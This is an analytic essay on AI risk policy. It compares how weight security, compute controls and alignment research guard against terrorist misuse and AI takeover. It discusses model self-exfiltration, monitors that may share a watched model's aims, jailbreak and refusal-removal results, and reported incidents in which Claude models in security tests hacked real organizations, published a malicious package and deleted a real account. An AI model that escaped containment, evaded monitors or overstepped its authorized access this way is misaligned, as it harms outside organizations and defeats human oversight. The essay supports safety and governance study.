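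Even perfect weight security would leave a rival state with other ways to catch up. It could use distillation, training a new model on the answers of an existing one. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reports that the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accuse Chinese AI companies of doing this to American models. Spies could also learn how a company trains its models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that someone can give away some of these methods in a brief conversation. Guarding the weights would slow the rival down but probably would not stop it from competing.

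**A model copies itself out.** Self-copying belongs to the step in the takeover chain where the system gains the means to resist control. Developers already treat weight security as a defense against self-copying. Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might cause a catastrophe through its own actions has a section on protecting the weights, and its report on a later model, Mythos Preview, treats self-copying as a separate danger.

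The most useful protection for both goals is a limit on how fast data can leave the system that stores the weights. It slows a spy stealing the weights and a model copying itself out equally. If the weights take up two terabytes and the hardware lets out at most one megabyte a second, copying them would take about 23 days, even if nothing else used the connection. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about this measure. Some thought it would be extremely useful and cause little inconvenience, while others thought it would fail to stop thieves and badly disrupt legitimate work.

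Many other protections, such as background checks and guards, work only against people. A model that writes much of the company's code, perhaps including some of the code meant to contain it, has an insider's access. It may also be as good as a state's hackers at finding software flaws. RAND's levels are based on human attackers, so a company cannot assume that SL3, or even SL5, would contain a hostile model more capable than any of those attackers.

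*Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes models from both companies that got out of internal tests and hacked other organizations. Doing this is easier than carrying off terabytes of weights, but it still means that barriers set up by leading developers have failed. Anthropic later admitted that its audits before release had not warned of misalignment this severe, so a company cannot count on knowing in advance which model needs the strongest containment.

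A misaligned model may also not need to leave the company's computers to cause harm. The Mythos Preview report treats an unauthorized copy running inside the company as a separate danger, one that limits on outgoing data do not prevent.

**Someone with authorized access causes the harm.** SL3 is meant to stop employees from stealing the weights, even though they start with more access than an outside thief. An employee who misuses the model without taking the weights presents a different problem.

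The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a small example of unauthorized access that better protection against copying would not have prevented, because nobody took any weights. In April 2026, a tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a credential for its models and had used the models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could reach Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block dangerous biological requests.

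Senior people could do much more damage. They might remove a model's safeguards for a private project, or secretly train it to obey them. Anthropic's policy recommends that controls apply to everyone up to the chief executive once models can automate research. Such controls could stop an employee from making a weapon and a small group from seizing permanent power.

| Threat | RAND level aimed at it | Does it help to prevent copying? | Does it help to monitor activity inside the company? |
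|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists steal the weights | SL3 | Yes | Yes, if they work through an employee or an employee's account |
| A state steals the weights | SL4 or SL5 | Yes, though the state can copy abilities in other ways | Yes, if it has spies inside |
| A model copies itself out | None | Yes | Yes |
| An authorized person misuses the model | SL3 and above for theft only | Only if the person takes the weights | Yes |

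Internal monitoring therefore protects against the widest range of threats. Anthropic wants to have complete records of its critical development work by January 2027, with AI searching them for suspicious behavior by human and AI insiders. In August, according to ai.rud.is, its monitoring still missed some employees and some activity on sensitive clusters. Using AI for monitoring also adds a risk that ordinary security does not have, because a monitoring system that shares the aims of the model it watches may not flag evidence against it.

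### What weight security leaves open

Guarding weights achieves nothing once the developer has published them, and RAND leaves such models out of its scheme. This limitation matters more as open-weight models improve. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that China's embrace of them is narrowing the capability gap with the United States. The usual answer is that the most capable models are still private, so new dangers appear in those models first, and securing their weights gives time to prepare.

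Protecting model weights may stay useful for longer against an AI takeover than against terrorism. A terrorist has no reason to steal a private model once an equally helpful one is free to download, so protection against misuse may last only until open-weight models catch up. A takeover is most likely to come from the strongest system in existence, so keeping that system contained remains useful however many weaker models are in circulation.

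Weight security also does little to restrain the developer. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was using an unreleased model heavily inside the company for coding and other work, with no plans to release it. If such a model had dangerous aims, the company could protect it perfectly from thieves and still give it more and more responsibility. Weight security would also do little to stop a government with lawful access from using the model for repression or war.

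Security does make other restraints possible, though. If a developer finds that a model is dangerous, switching it off works only if nobody else has a copy. A treaty to pause development would also be hard to maintain if a country outside it could steal the latest model and carry on. Someone concerned about takeover therefore has good reason to support weight security, even though a company must still decide to stop.

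RAND expects SL4 to reduce researchers' productivity and convenience much more than SL3. Some of its experts would let at most a few dozen people handle the weights, while others thought such a strict limit unnecessary or unworkable. Better software could ease the conflict between security and research by letting researchers run experiments without being able to copy the model.

Someone who fears a takeover might welcome slower research, but only if less careful developers slow down too. Otherwise the secure company falls behind, which is the reason Anthropic gives for not promising SL4 unilaterally. Someone who mainly fears terrorists has less reason to accept slower research, because SL3 already covers well-resourced terrorist groups. The most expensive protections, at SL4 and SL5, are aimed at states. People who worry about a reckless race, a permanent dictatorship or a model that can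 hack as well as a state can have the strongest reason to support them.

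## Do limits on computing power reach both threats?

Weight security controls who can copy a finished model. Limits on compute act earlier by restricting who can train a powerful model, though some also affect who can run one.

### Why governments can control compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024), the standard analysis, identifies four features that make computing power useful for governing AI. It is detectable, because training a large model often takes thousands of specialized chips in a data center that draws a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because a government can keep a chip out of someone's hands far more easily than it can withhold data, an algorithm or a trained model. It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and operations. Finally, a few companies dominate the hardest steps of making AI chips, including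 design, fabrication and production of the machines that print the finest circuits. A government that uses these features can see who is developing advanced AI and influence which systems they build.

Limits on computing power apply much better to training than to use. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI work) to train but only a few to run. The training hardware fills an industrial building, while the hardware for running the finished model would fit in a closet.

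### Training-compute thresholds

A training-compute threshold places legal duties on the developer of any model trained with more than a set number of operations. California's frontier AI law, signed in 2025, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ carries systemic risk. Neither law limits how much compute a developer may use. The thresholds place the heaviest duties, such as reporting serious incidents, on the few companies making the most capable models.

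Thresholds set for general models miss specialized ones. In 2024, EvolutionaryScale trained ESM3, a model for designing proteins, with about 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold. An executive order that President Biden signed in 2023 set a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, 10²³ operations instead of the 10²⁶ for general models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

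### Customer checks by cloud providers

Many developers rent their chips, so the companies that own the data centers could check who is renting and why. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers. The providers would also have to tell the government when a foreigner used their services to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks, as Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers* explains. The proposal rested partly on the Biden order, and Washington has since focused on Chinese companies instead.

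Those companies can rent chips abroad that they are not allowed to buy. At the start of 2026, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not treat cloud services as exports. In January, the House voted 369 to 22 for a bill to let BIS regulate remote access (*House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). In November, BIS moved to license the chips rather than the service. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a seller has needed a license since November 19 if it knows that a data center will use the chips to provide "significant" compute to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license. BIS (2026) said the rule is meant to keep companies from using data centers in third countries to get around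 existing restrictions.

The rule counts compute as significant above 12 million units of a US performance measure, equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its peak, 760 chips could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in about a year. The rule therefore covers computing power well below the frontier, but a terrorist group renting eight chips would fall far short of the limit, even if it were based in an embargoed country.

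### Chip export controls

Export controls have the longest record of the four instruments. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and the November rule extended license requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because buyers there might pass chips on. The same rule formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have created a worldwide licensing system and controlled exports of some model weights.

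Congress is close to going further. In July 2026, Senator Jim Banks got his AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's version of the annual defense bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Beijing objected to the plan to include it and two related measures (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled his support for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026, quoting Politico). His was the last approval the measures needed to go into the bill, according to Faisal (*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Both chambers must still pass the bill.

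The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips and their equivalents to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines and give allied countries 150 days to align their own rules. The Chip Security Act deals with chip smuggling, which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing.

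The sponsors' main concern is competition with China, so any effect on mass casualties or takeover is a by-product. Fewer chips would probably slow Chinese developers, including those that publish their weights, and so delay terrorists' access to downloadable models with a given ability. The shortage would also give American companies a longer lead. Whether they would use that lead to work on safety is part of the wider argument over racing and pausing.

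### Checking where chips are and what they compute

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require, within a year, a way to detect whether an exported chip has been diverted. The options include site inspections, company declarations and location signals. For a location signal, a server at a known site can send the chip a message and time the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within ten milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometers away.

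In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives had privately told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, that the company could do the tracking. Foster said they never put this in writing. But on November 30 Nvidia announced that foreign companies that rent out its chips would have to install software that can track the chips for US government audits, which makes the industry's doubts harder to believe.

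The bill has weaknesses even if the technology works. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post about the version that a House committee passed in March, Rehman (2026) points out that the bill allows "periodic" inspections and does not require surprise ones. A smuggler who knows the inspection date can move the evidence. The department could also choose inspections instead of location signals.

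Location checks don't show what a chip is doing. Workload verification would show whether a cluster is training a model or running one, ideally without exposing the owner's secrets. No country requires it. Barnett describes the work as early and says the mechanisms must get past the prototype stage and withstand attacks by states before governments can rely on them.

### How fast a threshold goes out of date

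Better algorithms and training data steadily reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, it takes log *F* ÷ log *r* years to fall by a factor of *F*.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 for *r*, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 50. At the best guess, an ability first reached with 10²⁶ operations would take 10²⁵ a year later and 10²⁴ after two years. An older, widely used estimate of 3 covers only pre-training, the first and largest stage of training in the models it was based on.

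| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ | Years from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times (low end of Epoch AI's range) | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 3 times (older pre-training estimate) | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 10 times (Epoch AI's best guess) | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 50 times (high end of Epoch AI's range) | 0.6 | 1.2 |

At the chip speed assumed above and a rent of $2 per chip per hour, the final training run would cost about $140 million at 10²⁶, $14 million at 10²⁵ and $1.4 million at 10²⁴. Staff, data and failed attempts would add a lot to these costs. Even so, on the best guess, a project that only a large company or a state could afford would become affordable to a rich criminal group within two years.

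The rate at which algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given capability is very uncertain. Published estimates run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, partly because developers seldom disclose how much compute they used. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked directly for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute, and also got a very wide range. Scher (2025), in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, fitted trends to models released from 2023 to 2025 and got 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how he averaged them. After weighing other evidence, he forecast 20-fold. One critic called the method unreliable because some of its trends exceeded 10,000-fold a year, but still predicted that the compute needed for one particular test score would fall about thirteenfold in the next twelve months. The critic thought even that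 would overstate real progress, because developers tune their models to the tests.

Scher measured how fast followers catch up, which is the right rate for estimating when a dangerous ability will need little compute. Followers can distill a model that already exists, an advantage leaders lack. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's abilities for 3% of the compute.

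Another doubt is that people with little hardware may have to wait longer than the table implies, unless they can distill a stronger model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help much more at large scale: the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. When Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* held compute fixed at a very small 10¹⁸ operations, efficiency took about 13 months to double, compared with eight months in the older estimate. At the slower pace, the compute needed takes about three and a half years to fall tenfold.

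### What this means for each threat

Takeover scenarios usually start with the largest training runs, which compute rules are good at identifying. More efficient training can weaken these rules by letting developers match an older model's abilities with less compute. This matters less for takeover because leading developers tend to use efficiency gains to build more capable models instead. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations therefore still covers the newest and strongest systems as long as their developers keep using that much compute. A takeover could still begin below the threshold if an AI system doing AI research found a far more efficient way to train its successor.

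The threshold gives regulators time to prepare for misuse. If a model trained with 10²⁶ operations is the first that can help amateurs grow a pathogen, regulators can learn of the danger while only a few companies can build such a model. They would then have an estimated one or two years to stockpile vaccines or improve the screening of DNA orders before others can train an equivalent. After that, models below the threshold could have the same ability. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁴ would cover many harmless models and still miss a small biological tool. A separate, much lower limit for models trained on biological data, like the one in Biden's executive order, makes more sense.

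Most terrorists wouldn't train their own model. Four people plotting to release a plague in an airport, for example, would need an existing model and enough hardware to run it. No computing threshold, export control or location check covers a single server in a rented office.

Customer checks come closest to serving both goals. A model that has copied itself out of a company needs chips to run on, and the obvious way to get them is to rent them. A cloud provider that verifies its customers' identities would make renting harder for both the model and the plotters. But either could recruit someone with a clean record, and the 2024 proposal covered only foreign customers.

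Knowing where the chips are would also help in an emergency. Barnett mentions a RAND study of how governments might respond to an AI that had spread across the internet, including by shutting down the global network or setting off high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. Even those might fail, since some data centers have shielding. Cutting power to the buildings that house the chips is a much better option, if nearly all of them are known.

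### Capping training under international verification

All these rules leave developers free to train as large a model as they can afford. Barnett considers a stricter regime, based on a treaty that MIRI researchers proposed in 2025. States would ban training runs above a set amount of compute and move every sizable cluster of AI chips into monitored data centers. They would track new chips from the factory so that only those data centers received them. They would also restrict research that makes the ban easier to evade and let one another check compliance.

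Checking would be hardest at military sites. A country would have to show its rivals that it had no large stock of hidden chips. Satellite images, electricity use and suppliers' records could provide some of the proof without a visit. If nobody trusted the monitoring devices, states could switch their chips off and let foreign inspectors confirm that the chips had no power, though this would also stop their useful work. Barnett cites the START treaties as a precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspection of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. He thinks leaders are unlikely to agree to anything similar on AI today.

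The plan is meant mainly to prevent an AI takeover. It would leave existing models running, so people plotting attacks would keep whatever help they can already get. It would stop future models from giving them more help, but a government that feared only terrorists could pursue that goal with much less burdensome measures, such as safeguards on the models and controls on laboratory supplies. Someone who expects a superintelligence to escape every safeguard has far more reason to accept the burden of not building it.

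Algorithmic progress weakens a cap more than it weakens a reporting threshold. If algorithms become ten times more efficient each year, a developer who stays at 10²⁶ operations would after two years get results that would have taken 10²⁸ at the start. States would have to keep lowering the cap and inspecting smaller clusters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example using the older rate of threefold a year. A model that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 would take about 1,000 in 2024. Cheaper hardware adds to the problem, since a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much compute each year. This is why Barnett thinks that restraint lasting more than a few months would also need limits on research, perhaps enforced by tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly, which is far more intrusive than counting chips.

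However, a cap might itself slow algorithmic progress. If the largest gains appear only at large scale, developers who cannot scale up will miss many of them. They would also have no stronger model to distill. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that money spent on compute also drives better algorithms. In its model, the length of task that AI can complete grows in proportion to compute, so a cap would be very effective. But the model excludes the possibility that AI systems could keep improving themselves without more compute, which is what people who fear takeover worry about most. Epoch AI also notes that models improved in the past year with little growth in training compute, probably because of better data.

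### Run-time compute, distributed training and timing

Current reasoning models give better answers when they work on a question for longer, so a model trained below the cap could become dangerous if its owner ran it on enough chips. Barnett replies that this may be possible only on large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching. That is a fair answer when the danger is thousands of copies doing AI research around the clock. It is less convincing when someone planning a biological attack wants to know why a culture failed, because a single server might work that out overnight.

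A developer could also split a training run among many clusters, each too small to need monitoring. Both leading AI companies and smaller groups are publishing better ways to do this. At the chip speed used above, a 10²⁶ FLOP run lasting a year takes about 8,000 H100s, or 80 hidden clusters of 100 chips each. Intelligence agencies would have a reasonable chance of noticing so many clusters. A 10²⁴ FLOP run needs only one, so distributed training becomes much more dangerous as better algorithms reduce the computation needed. States could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or ask internet providers to look for unusual patterns of data transfer, but a competent adversary might disguise the traffic.

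Timing may be the most serious difficulty for a cap. Barnett's plan lets existing models keep running because he considers them not yet catastrophically dangerous. He would count a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could do much of the work of creating a dangerous successor, and on Anthropic's timetable for automated research, such a model could arrive as soon as early 2027. Once it exists, limits on training are no longer enough. Deleting it would not be enough either, because its weights might take up only about a terabyte and no one knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. Governments would then have to monitor every cluster able to run it, including ones with only a few chips, which is the same problem that makes compute rules so weak against terrorists.

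## Does alignment research reduce misuse or make it easier?

Alignment research tries to make a powerful model behave as people intend, whereas limits on compute restrict who can build or run one. It is the most direct safeguard against AI takeover, because a system with only the intended aims would not try to take power from the people who built it. Whether it also prevents misuse depends on whose intentions the model follows.

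### Aligned with whom?

A model aligned with its user does whatever the user asks, which is useful to most customers but also to people who want to release a plague. An intermediate version of GPT-4 came close to this, because OpenAI trained the model to be as helpful as possible before training it to be harmless. When a tester played a radical who wanted to slow AI progress, this version suggested assassinating leaders in the field, naming them and giving reasons. Nobody suggests that OpenAI meant to release it, but *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) uses the case to show that some alignment work can raise the risk of misuse.

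A model aligned with its developer refuses to help users who want to commit murder, because the developer doesn't want to help them. But it offers no protection against the developer, or against a government that controls the developer. Guest and colleagues call this the bad principal problem, where the principal is whoever the system works for. Better alignment lets a bad principal do more with the system.

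Developers can also train a model to refuse to help with serious harm, whoever asks. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models takes this approach. According to excerpts in *Constitutional Adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026), Claude should not give real help with weapons that could kill many people, even if the user is probably doing vaccine research. The constitution also rules out "blind obedience", including to Anthropic, so a model trained this way might refuse an order from its own developer.

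A model whose values turn out to be wrong could resist correction. Anthropic therefore puts support for human oversight above Claude's other ethical judgments. Claude may decline to take part in something, but it should not undermine people with proper authority who try to stop or correct it. This helps guard against AI takeover, but it also lets anyone who gains control of the training remove Claude's refusals.

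### The argument for a tradeoff

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that surpasses humans at virtually every intellectual task. They start from the premise that misaligned AGI is dangerous. Power and resources are useful for almost any goal, so a system able to dominate humanity would usually have a reason to do so.

They consider two objections. The first is that moderate power may serve a goal as well as extreme power, without a fight. They reply that a vastly superior system would lose little by fighting, and that extreme power seems likely to serve many open-ended goals better. Maximizing pleasure is an open-ended goal, unlike having fun tonight. The second objection is that an AI might act on a mix of learned habits instead of pursuing a goal consistently. They reply that an AGI would almost certainly be able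 to plan, and that the habits training selects for usefulness could include grabbing power. They say this makes the danger credible but does not establish it.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's next premise is that people could misuse aligned AGI on the same scale. If a system could disempower humanity for its own purposes, it could do so for whoever controls it. A would-be dictator needs this control, because an unaligned system would not reliably carry out a long plan for him. Control matters less for attacks that need only a little help. A model that nobody fully controls might still explain correctly why a pathogen won't grow, and they accept that partial alignment could be enough for a single catastrophic act.

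They argue that reducing one of the two risks need not, in principle, increase the other. If an AGI served the interests of every being that matters morally, there would be no one outside that group for it to harm. Researchers could also try to build systems with limited goals, because such systems would have less reason to seek power.

Another possibility is static alignment, in which a system's goals match its principal's current goals but do not change with them. Such a system would be less useful for a long campaign of misuse than a dynamically aligned one, which adapts to its principal's changing wishes. However, a statically aligned system becomes misaligned once its principal's goals diverge from its own.

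The last premise is that many current techniques raise the risk of misuse. Because this is a claim about practice, the paper examines each technique separately.

| Technique | How it works | Effect on misuse, in their view |
|---|---|---|
| Representation engineering | Adds or removes patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to traits such as honesty | Raises the risk, because the same method can make a model dishonest or power-seeking |
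| Learning from feedback | Rewards answers preferred by people, or by another AI that applies written principles | Training for helpfulness raises the risk, while training for harmlessness pushes the other way |
| Corrigibility | Keeps the system open to correction from outside | Raises the risk, because whoever controls the system can give it new goals |
| Robustness | Keeps behavior stable when inputs are unfamiliar or hostile | Probably lowers the risk, by blocking jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safeguards) |

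### Does the tradeoff hold for refusal training?

Refusal training is the hardest case for Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's argument, since it exists to prevent misuse. They call it a counterweight, but point out that a model with too little training in helpfulness or honesty would be much less dangerous even without refusal training.

That is true, but no company would sell such a model. Without refusal training, the realistic alternative is a helpful model that answers harmful requests, like the intermediate version of GPT-4. Compared with that, refusal training clearly reduces misuse. Guest and colleagues point out that companies also have strong commercial reasons to make their models helpful, whether or not anyone funds safety research. A grant for better refusals therefore mostly improves refusals rather than helpfulness.

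The argument that alignment research makes misuse easier is stronger when someone dangerous does the training. Anyone with a model's weights can use alignment methods to train away its refusals, and Guest and colleagues cite work in which researchers removed most of a model's safety features for a few hundred dollars on consumer-grade computers. Anthropic researchers acknowledged that constitutional AI, the form of learning from AI feedback they introduced, makes it "easier to train pernicious systems."

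Refusal training reduces misuse when a responsible developer does it and keeps the model's weights secure. Publishing better ways to control models also helps irresponsible developers, and nobody has measured by how much. The basic methods have been public for years, so the extra help from each new paper may be small.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also find that making AI act less independently lowers the risk of takeover but removes one obstacle to misuse. An AGI that firmly pursued a goal of resisting misuse would probably succeed most of the time, whereas a passive tool cannot deliberately resist it.

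They do not want researchers to abandon alignment. They recommend more work on robustness and on AI control, which tries to keep people safe even if a model is working against them. They also propose a program of "worst-case AI safety" to look for ways to prevent takeover without giving anyone finer control over what a model does.

### An adapter meant to reduce both risks

Lowet and Kurzeja tested whether one small addition to a model could reduce both misuse and misalignment. They had Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 documents based on Claude's constitution, including fictional stories and conversations in which an AI gives advice on difficult problems. It also wrote a similar number based on a handbook about careful work, which had no moral content. Neither set contained harmful requests or jailbreaks.

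They then trained a small set of adjustments to a model's weights, called a low-rank adapter, on each set of documents. Subtracting one from the other removes what the two have in common, such as style and format, and leaves mostly the effect of the constitution's values:

new weights = *W* + α(*C* − *K*)

*W* is the original weights, *C* is the change learned from the constitution documents, and *K* is the change learned from the handbook documents. The strength, α, was 1 in the main tests. A company could raise α during a suspicious conversation without retraining the model.

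The main tests used Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight model with about four billion weights. The figures below are averages over three training runs.

| Test | Without the adapter | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Four standard jailbreaks succeed | 35% | 4% |
| At least one of 75 random rewordings succeeds | 76% | 13% |
| An AI attacker succeeds by refining single prompts | 44% | 3% |
| An AI attacker succeeds by escalating gradually over a conversation | 99% | 75% |
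| An AI attacker succeeds by approaching through related topics | 95% | 59% |
| The model, acting as an email agent, leaks embarrassing information | 39% | 3% |
| The model refuses harmless requests | 5% | 24% |
| The model solves programming tasks | 46% | 25% |
| The model uses software tools correctly | 78% | 64% |

One adapter can evidently reduce some misuse and some misaligned behavior at once. A written instruction summarizing the constitution lowered the success rate of gradual escalation by less than one percentage point, much less than the adapter did. But even with the adapter, that attack still succeeded three times out of four, and the model lost almost half of its programming score. A company that sells coding agents would be reluctant to accept that loss for every customer, although it might for a flagged account.

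The results are also weaker evidence about takeover than about misuse. In a separate audit, one AI drew the model into difficult situations and another scored the model's bad behavior from 1 to 10. The score for helping with cyber, biological or chemical harm fell from 7.0 to about 2.5. Unfaithful reasoning, in which the model's stated reasons don't match what it does, fell only from 7.8 to about 7.2. Self-preservation stayed at about 2.0, which left little room for improvement. Unfaithful reasoning and self-preservation matter most for a system that might deceive its developers and resist shutdown.

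One side result supports Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung. The adapter trained only on the careful-work handbook made the model much easier to misuse. The attacker that refined single prompts had succeeded 44% of the time without the adapter, and succeeded nearly always with it. Teaching a model to work carefully can evidently weaken its refusals unintentionally.

Lowet and Kurzeja tested only models with up to about eight billion weights, far fewer than frontier models have, and did not test attackers who could tamper with the adapter. Anyone who steals or downloads the weights could leave the adapter off, so the adapter is useful mainly to companies that run their own models.

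### Could the protections fail together?

Developers hope that several imperfect techniques will together give good protection. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten will fail in only one of ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, they will all fail 10% of the time. Dung and Mai (2025) use this calculation in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* to explain why they looked for shared weaknesses. They checked seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that could defeat them.

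The cheapest and most popular techniques overlapped heavily. Learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model are all vulnerable to five of the same conditions:

- AI abilities grow beyond what the supervisor can handle, or jump suddenly.
- The model learns early in training to fake good behavior.
- Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes the model behave badly in general.
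- Judging an answer turns out to be about as hard as producing it.
- Good behavior in training does not carry over to new situations.

These judgments are theoretical, and Dung and Mai call them exploratory. They still matter for preventing both mass casualties and extinction. If a developer uses the same kind of training to teach a model to refuse terrorists and to accept human oversight, one failure could remove both protections.

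Representation engineering had only two of the seven weaknesses, early faking and poor generalization. Debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, might expose the faking. Dung and Mai therefore suggest combining the two methods, though good behavior could still break down in new situations. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect representation engineering to be among the techniques that help misusers. It may give a bad developer unusually precise control, even though it adds unusually independent protection against takeover.

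### When partial success makes things worse

Alignment research could also increase harm by making a model just safe enough to release, which Guest and colleagues call the dangerous valley. Suppose a company would gain $10 billion by releasing a model and lose $100 billion in a catastrophe, while the world would gain $50 billion and lose $10 trillion. Release benefits the company on average if the chance of catastrophe is below 10%, but it benefits the world only if the chance is below 0.5%. Research that lowers the chance from above 10% to between these two thresholds could therefore lead the company to release a model that harms the world on average.

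In a hypothetical case, a company withholds a model that has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, but releases it once researchers cut the chance to 5%. The world then takes on an expected loss of $500 billion for a gain of $50 billion. Only further research to lower the risk, or a regulator able to block the release, can prevent this outcome. The catastrophe could be a terrorist attack or an AI takeover, so the problem affects efforts to prevent both mass casualties and human extinction.

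The example assumes that the company would otherwise wait. Leading companies already release new models every few months, and making a model safer is an improvement if the company would have released it anyway. The valley is a more serious concern for decisions that companies have not yet made, such as whether to let AI systems run research with little supervision.

Guest and colleagues describe two further problems with alignment work. It can make AI more useful and profitable, which pays for more powerful systems, and it can hide warning signs. Microsoft could probably have used existing methods to prevent much of its Bing chatbot's bad public behavior in 2023. Guest and colleagues think it may have been good for the world that the company didn't, because the episode did little damage and alerted people to a problem that those methods might not solve in stronger models.

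They still consider alignment work extremely valuable. They advise governments and foundations to fund work that reduces danger much more than it increases usefulness, such as training systems not to seek more power than they need. Companies have less reason to fund such work.

### Harm from misaligned AI without a takeover

Alignment can also prevent casualties unrelated to misuse. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real organizations' systems during security tests.

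The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of information. Irregular, a company that builds such tests, supplied the environment, according to Anthropic's first account in July. The instructions described a fictional target and stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions did not specify which systems were off limits, and the models ran without the filters that normally block hacking.

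- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package in PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install code. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked a password or similar credential, which the model used to enter a security company's live database.
- **Claude Opus 4.7** found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. Its written reasoning recognized that the website was real, but it downloaded user records and deleted an account anyway.
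- **An unreleased research model** lost access to its target when the machine shut down on schedule. It then broke into unrelated systems nearby, and stopped after recognizing a real company's name.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** accidentally cut off its own target and tried to abandon the task. The command to quit did not work. After that it broke into another organization's machine and read one person's private information.

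In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models' reasoning often described the internet as a simulation. It had changed this view by September. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and they classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly treated the evidence as real only about 1% of the time.

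Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with changes. Hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention that possibility but barely changed its actions. It dropped the original plan only when told outright in a message that the system was live. A reminder to stay within the task stopped the model 90% of the time when placed immediately before the next step, but only 40% of the time when placed three steps earlier.

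Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly to finish their tasks. It found no evidence that they had aims beyond the assigned exercise or tried to hide what they had done. It also thought such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack something. But the configuration error can't explain everything, because *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model still took unauthorized actions.

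Nobody died in these incidents, and they fell far short of an AI takeover. But the same recklessness in a hospital's network could kill patients, so someone who cared only about mass casualties would have reason to fund work on this kind of misalignment. That work also seems to do little to make misuse easier, since a terrorist gains almost nothing from a model that checks whether it has permission.

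Newer models did better in a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks changes to its training, including more alignment exercises, may explain part of the improvement. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the test may not predict what they would do on the real internet.

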